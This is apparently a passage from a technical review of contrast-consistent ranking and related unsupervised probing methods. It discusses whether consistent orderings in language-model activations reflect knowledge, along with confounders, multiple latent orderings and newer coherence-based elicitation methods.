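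Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found both patterns in the same models. They averaged the activations of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B for each value of a quantity, such as how deeply a bracket is nested. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation between these averages in the middle and later layers. For the magnitude of numbers, measured in powers of ten, it took four or five directions, and the values followed no clear order along them. Probes trained with labels could still predict part of the magnitude, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) between 0.54 and 0.69.

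A direction for magnitude can exist without being prominent. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used labels to train probes on Mistral-7B that predict the logarithm of a number. In artificial questions that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², a single direction worked for both notations with an R² above 0.998. A separate probe, trained and tested on scientific papers, reached an R² of 0.51. Probes trained on one notation transferred poorly to the other, with an R² of 0.56 from decimals to scientific notation and 0.34 for the reverse. Poor transfer between different kinds of ranking would therefore not prove that they have no direction in common, because a probe trained on only one kind of example can miss a shared direction.

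Numbers may be an unusual case. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that different families of models represent numbers in wave-like patterns, and that measurements which ignore these patterns misjudge how accurately the models encode order. Even if a probe finds no straight line for numbers, there could still be one for countries or reviews.

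### Larger and newer models

The best evidence that reading activations without labels can beat prompting on larger models comes from a method related to CCR, which Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They tested 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The models compared two texts, for example to decide which summary was more coherent or which ending suited a story. Each comparison had one version ending in "Choice 1" and another ending in "Choice 2". The researchers centred each version's activations, as in CCS, and subtracted one set from the other. They used the direction in which these differences varied most as the probe, fitting it on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half.

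The probe agreed with human judgements better than prompting did for every model except the smallest Qwen 2.5, even though prompting benefited from averaging over both orders of the two texts. Within a family of models, the probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one. Stoehr and colleagues removed a similar claim from their abstract, but the evidence here comes from far more models.

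The probes also transferred well. On Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. For judging news summaries, all five probes trained on the other datasets reached the same F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Most of the probes' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one another, ignoring the sign.

Singh's nearly perpendicular directions seem to contradict this, but the two methods probably measure different things. A probe on "Choice 1" and "Choice 2" can detect whether the stated choice is right, which the model may represent similarly for summaries and stories. A single-item prompt has no stated choice, so the probe has to find the item's position on a scale, and each scale may have its own direction. If so, probes trained on pair prompts should transfer between different kinds of ranking better than probes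 trained on single-item prompts.

The results of Maiya and colleagues therefore support only part of the case for CCR. They used pair prompts, which take the most compute of CCR's prompt types, and their method had no consistency term or margin. They judged pairs without assembling full rankings. Their results make it more plausible that activations contain better comparisons than a model's answers do, but provide no evidence for the margin, triplet or ordinal regression losses.

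In two studies from 2026, probes on newer models were much more accurate than the models' own answers, though both studies trained their probes with labels. Yuchi and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation. The model answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 99 per cent of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, had models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 grade images, for example by a person's age or the severity of an eye disease. The models' answers were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes. Some of that gap is expected, because a probe trained with labels learns where human graders draw the line between one grade and the next.

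The gap may be smaller in stronger models. GPT-4.1 answered 94 per cent of the questions about numbers correctly without a probe. Maiya and colleagues tested models from 2024, and their prompting baseline used the model's immediate preference between "1" and "2", with no reasoning beforehand. They expected the advantage of probes to shrink as models got better at following instructions. Current models follow instructions much better and often reason at length before answering, so they would be harder for a probe to beat.

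## Whether a consistent ordering is the model's knowledge

Stoehr and colleagues present CCR as a way to draw out a language model's "ranking knowledge". On this reading, a CCR ranking of countries by area shows what the model knows about area. The argument has the same form as the one for CCS and rests on three premises:

- The model's activations represent the true ordering of the countries by area.
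- The true ordering is consistent. If Russia is larger than Canada and Canada is larger than China, then Russia is larger than China.
- Few other features of the activations are consistent in this way.

If all three hold, a probe that gives consistent scores has probably found the model's knowledge of area.

Models plausibly represent well-known facts, and any quantity gives a consistent ordering. The weak point is the claim that few other features are consistent. This claim has some appeal for yes-no questions, because truth reverses when "Yes" changes to "No", while most properties of a text, such as its topic, stay the same. Rankings offer no similar way to rule out other features, since population, distance from the equator, the number of letters in a country's name and how often the name appears in text all put countries in a consistent order.

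### Features other than truth

The claim is doubtful even for yes-no questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups. For example, a probe could score the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when a question has an even number of words, and reverse the scores when the number is odd. The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the scores contain no information about the answers.

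Reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the CCS loss unchanged, and they proved that reversing any selection of them does too. (This proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike.)

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although the proofs show such probes exist, a linear probe may be unable to produce an arbitrary pattern of answers, and training may not find one that does. The first limitation hardly constrains CCR, because a linear probe can put a short list in almost any order.

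Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice using film reviews from IMDb. As usual in CCS, each review had one version ending in "positive" and another ending in "negative". They added the word "Banana" to both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They then trained CCS from 50 random starts on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

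Without the extra words, CCS, principal component analysis and a standard clustering method all identified the sentiment well. Adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50 per cent, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 per cent accuracy. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, however, principal component analysis and clustering still found the right answers with the extra words. A model trained to follow instructions was also less affected by them.

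A probe can do this even though both versions of a review end in the same extra word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because the model represents combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", as features in their own right. The gap between the two versions is then slightly different for "Banana" reviews and "Shed" reviews. Subtracting the averages removes what the two groups share and leaves the part that distinguishes them, which has opposite signs in the two groups. A probe that follows this remainder obeys the negation rule.

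Their remedy is to average the activations of the two versions of each question, cluster the questions by these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on prompts with distracting words from 53 to 77 per cent. It works because averaging a statement with its opposite largely cancels out truth, so the clusters form around other features. A single-item prompt has no opposite to average with, so clustering countries by their activations might group the large ones together. Normalising each cluster would then remove the difference that CCR needs.

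### Fame instead of area

Fame is a likely confounder in rankings. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare things such as mountains by height, gives the example of Mount Everest. It is the tallest mountain, but it is also more famous than most others and probably appears often near the word "tallest". A probe that ranked mountains by fame would put Everest at one end and appear to rank by height. To separate fame from the quantity being compared, the study used pairs in which the more popular item was the right answer exactly half the time. Stoehr and colleagues did not balance their lists in this way.

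A probe can also score well by finding the wrong quantity, because CCR ignores direction. For example, the order of four countries by area is Russia, Canada, China, India, and by population it is India, China, Russia, Canada. These orders disagree on five of the six pairs, so the reversed population order gets five of the six right for area. A probe that had found population would therefore score 83 per cent for area, with a tau of 0.67.

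Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more constraints would exclude such features, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict the text they write, and those beliefs can be consistent too. In another experiment, they added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to each review, with the opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.

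False beliefs about size can also form a complete ranking. The Mercator projection enlarges countries far from the equator, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa. Someone who judged areas from a Mercator map would be wrong about many pairs of countries but would never contradict themselves.

Models can also learn a consistent error about as readily as the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models learned from equal amounts of correct and incorrect material. When all the errors followed a single false rule, the models preferred the correct completion in 47 per cent of pairs, about the same as chance. With ten false rules, they preferred it in 90 per cent. The correct completion's share of the total probability did not rise, so the models apparently preferred it more often because the incorrect completions split the remaining probability.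 If the same holds for larger models, a widespread and consistent misconception about an ordering could be as prominent in the activations as the truth.

### The reply from Stoehr and colleagues

Farquhar and colleagues published their criticism in December 2023, three months after the first version of the CCR paper. In the final version, Stoehr and colleagues reply that CCR is "less affected by this concern". They write that their main aim is to predict rankings well by making consistent measurements across prompts. They also point to their comparison with the ordinal regression loss and their tests on lists the probe had not seen.

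This answer is reasonable for someone who only wants a useful ranking. If a probe sorts product reviews correctly, a company may not care which feature of the activations the probe uses. The tests on new lists also make it less likely that the probe succeeded by using accidental features of one list.

A probe can transfer between lists by using a feature that is only correlated with the right answer. If famous mountains tend to be tall and famous rivers tend to be long, a probe that ranks items by fame will carry over from mountains to rivers. Word frequency could have the same effect with adjectives, because intense words such as "microscopic" are often rarer than mild ones such as "small". Consistency has a similar limit, since a probe that ranked countries by fame in response to every prompt would be perfectly consistent without measuring area.

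Accepting the reply also means giving up much of the original purpose, which was to let users check what a model knows. If the probe has ranked countries by fame, a mistake in the ranking may be no evidence of what the model has learned about area. A user also needs the correct order to measure how well CCR predicts it, and that order is unavailable in the cases where a label-free method would help most.

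Stoehr and colleagues do not keep to the narrower aim throughout, either. In their impact statement, they write that constraining a model's output leads to "more consistent and thus more truthful ranking results". Here they infer truth from consistency, an inference that Farquhar and colleagues reject.

### Whether there is one ordering to find

The argument for CCR also assumes that the model has a single ordering. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this assumption on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared US cities by population, radioactive isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they were, and people by who should be sacrificed in an unavoidable car accident. For each task, the models judged all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

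A model with one ordering could still give inconsistent answers if it sometimes made random mistakes, but the mistakes would follow a pattern. If it chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A must be further from C than B is. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the answers fell short of this rule and compared the result with simulated answers from a single ordering with random mistakes.

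All seven models broke the rule more than a single ordering could explain, on all four tasks, even when the wording and the order of presentation stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The average excess varied greatly. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the accident task but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, which hardly matters in practice.

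Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which the model picks one of up to five orderings each time it answers. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the accident task.

Some models needed only one ordering for facts, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B on both cities and half-lives. But these two models' answers on those tasks had also broken the rule, so a mixture cannot be the whole explanation. The test treats mistakes as independent, so correlated mistakes could have a similar effect.

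Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers put it 3rd in two orderings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. A probe that returned one ranking might put Denver near the top, near the bottom or somewhere in between, and the user would see no sign that the model's answers about Denver conflict.

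Pair prompts would at least reveal the conflict by producing contradictory answers, which single-item CCR cannot do. Training single-item probes from many random starts and comparing them might also reveal some conflicts. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, this kind of comparison showed that CCS probes split between different features.

A single ordering does not prove knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives may have several competing orderings, while models without it settle on one uninformative ranking. All of this evidence comes from the models' answers. They say only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, and they did not look for these orderings in the activations.

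### Coherence in newer methods

Later researchers have had more success by asking for more than logical consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It works with the probabilities the model gives to answers, so it needs no probe. The score for a set of labels is

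score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To calculate mutual predictability, ICM shows the model all the labelled examples except one and records the log probability the model gives to the label of the example left out. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

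The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

For comparisons, each example is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which ICM's search labels true or false. The only logical rule is that "A over B" and "B over A" cannot both be true. The labels can still form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so unlike CCR, ICM does not force the answers into a ranking.

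Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared the results with CCS and with training on human-provided labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training with provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K: checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca: choosing the better of two responses | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5 |

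The labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K were correct answers, while each Alpaca label was one person's judgement of a comparison. ICM came close to the correct answers and did better than the individual judgements. CCS did much worse, even though Wen and colleagues chose its best layer and the better of its two directions.

Logical consistency contributed little to finding the right answers. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM did only slightly worse on TruthfulQA. ICM needed the rule on Alpaca, but mainly because the search gave every example the same label without it. Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

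Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that such methods are guided by the expectations the model learned in its original training, and succeed when those expectations are close to reality. On this account, coherence helps bring out the model's expectations but cannot correct them if they are coherent and wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they expected it to fail. They used pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as better. The prompt asked which poem was better but did not mention the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing. Labels based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent and easy to predict from one another, but the model's own idea of a good poem was more salient.

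A CCR prompt names the criterion, which should help the probe find the intended ordering. Canavan and colleagues tested whether such instructions work, using political statements from the LIAR dataset. Each statement was labeled for truth and for political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. With prompts about political leaning, the results of all the methods matched that label. With prompts about whether the same statements were factually correct, the results of nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better than truth. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes based on principal components.

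They also measured how much a distraction reduces accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem from GSM8K. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the answers, chosen at random. In another, one of the solutions had unusual punctuation, and in a third, one was written in a different tense.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
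|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

All the methods tested, including CCS, principal component analysis and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, lost accuracy when the added feature was highly salient. ICM itself was not tested. Normalising by cluster had worked against random words, but it did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

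These tests used yes-no questions and pairs, but the design of the LIAR experiment would suit CCR well. WikiLists ranks countries by both area and population, so one could give the probe the same countries with each prompt and check whether the order changes as it should. Stoehr and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Without one, a user has little way to notice that the probe has ranked by the wrong quantity, because the output is a complete and consistent ranking either way.
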